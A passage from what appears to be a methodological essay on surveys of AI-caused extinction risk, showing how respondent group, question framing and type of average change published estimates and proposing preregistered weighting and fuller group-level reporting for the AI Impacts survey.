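| AI-caused extinction by 2100, 2022 tournament | Superforecasters instead of AI experts | Median 3% becomes 0.38% | Published |
| Adapted general question | Harvard audience instead of 2023 researchers | Mean 16.2% becomes 50.5% | Published |
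| Existential risk from AI, asked of the public | Examples of rare events and "1 in X" answers | Estimates almost a million times lower | Published |

Citations and employer, the credentials people argue about most, have some of the smallest effects in the table. The unweighted estimate may still be inaccurate, but an analyst who wants to know why published estimates differ so much should first check who took part, what they were asked and which average was reported.

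### Reporting practice

An analyst who can choose among five credentials, three weighting strengths and three kinds of average can produce 45 estimates from a single question. If the analyst chooses after seeing the answers, they may pick the estimate that looks most sensible to them. To prevent this, the analyst can register the weights, group boundaries and type of average before collecting any data. Grace and colleagues preregistered their 2023 survey and its analysis, so adding a weighting plan would take little extra work. Anyone who weights the 2023 answers now has probably seen the main results and should describe the analysis as exploratory.

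The survey team should also publish each group's results on the general extinction question. The number of respondents, the mean, the median and the shares answering at least 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% would let readers calculate most of the weighted results they want. The groups should not overlap, because the "at least" groups blur the difference between newcomers and veterans. A table for under 5 years, 5 to 9, 10 to 19 and 20 or more would show that difference directly.

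The survey team should report the equal-weight estimate first, because it describes the sample without judging who knows most. It could then report estimates using correction weights, with the assumed size of each group, followed by estimates that give credentialed respondents two, five and ten times the weight of others. If the median stays at 5% throughout, weighting by that credential doesn't affect it at these strengths. If the median changes from 5% to 10%, the team should report both figures and the share of answers near the median, so that readers don't mistake a shift of a few respondents for a doubling of concern.

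Adamczewski's reanalysis is a useful model for presenting these results. He rates each change to the method on how much it affects the numbers and, separately, on how confident he is that it is an improvement. Replacing the mean with the median when combining forecasts of dates has a high impact, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. Allowing more flexible curves has a minimal impact, and he has high confidence that it is an improvement. A table of weights could include both ratings, so that readers don't treat a large effect as evidence that the weight is right.

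The survey team could add weights as another setting in the code for that reanalysis, which AI Impacts plans to use for later rounds. It could also give a random half of respondents the "1 in X" format, with and without examples of rare events, and test whether researchers' estimates change as much as the public's did.
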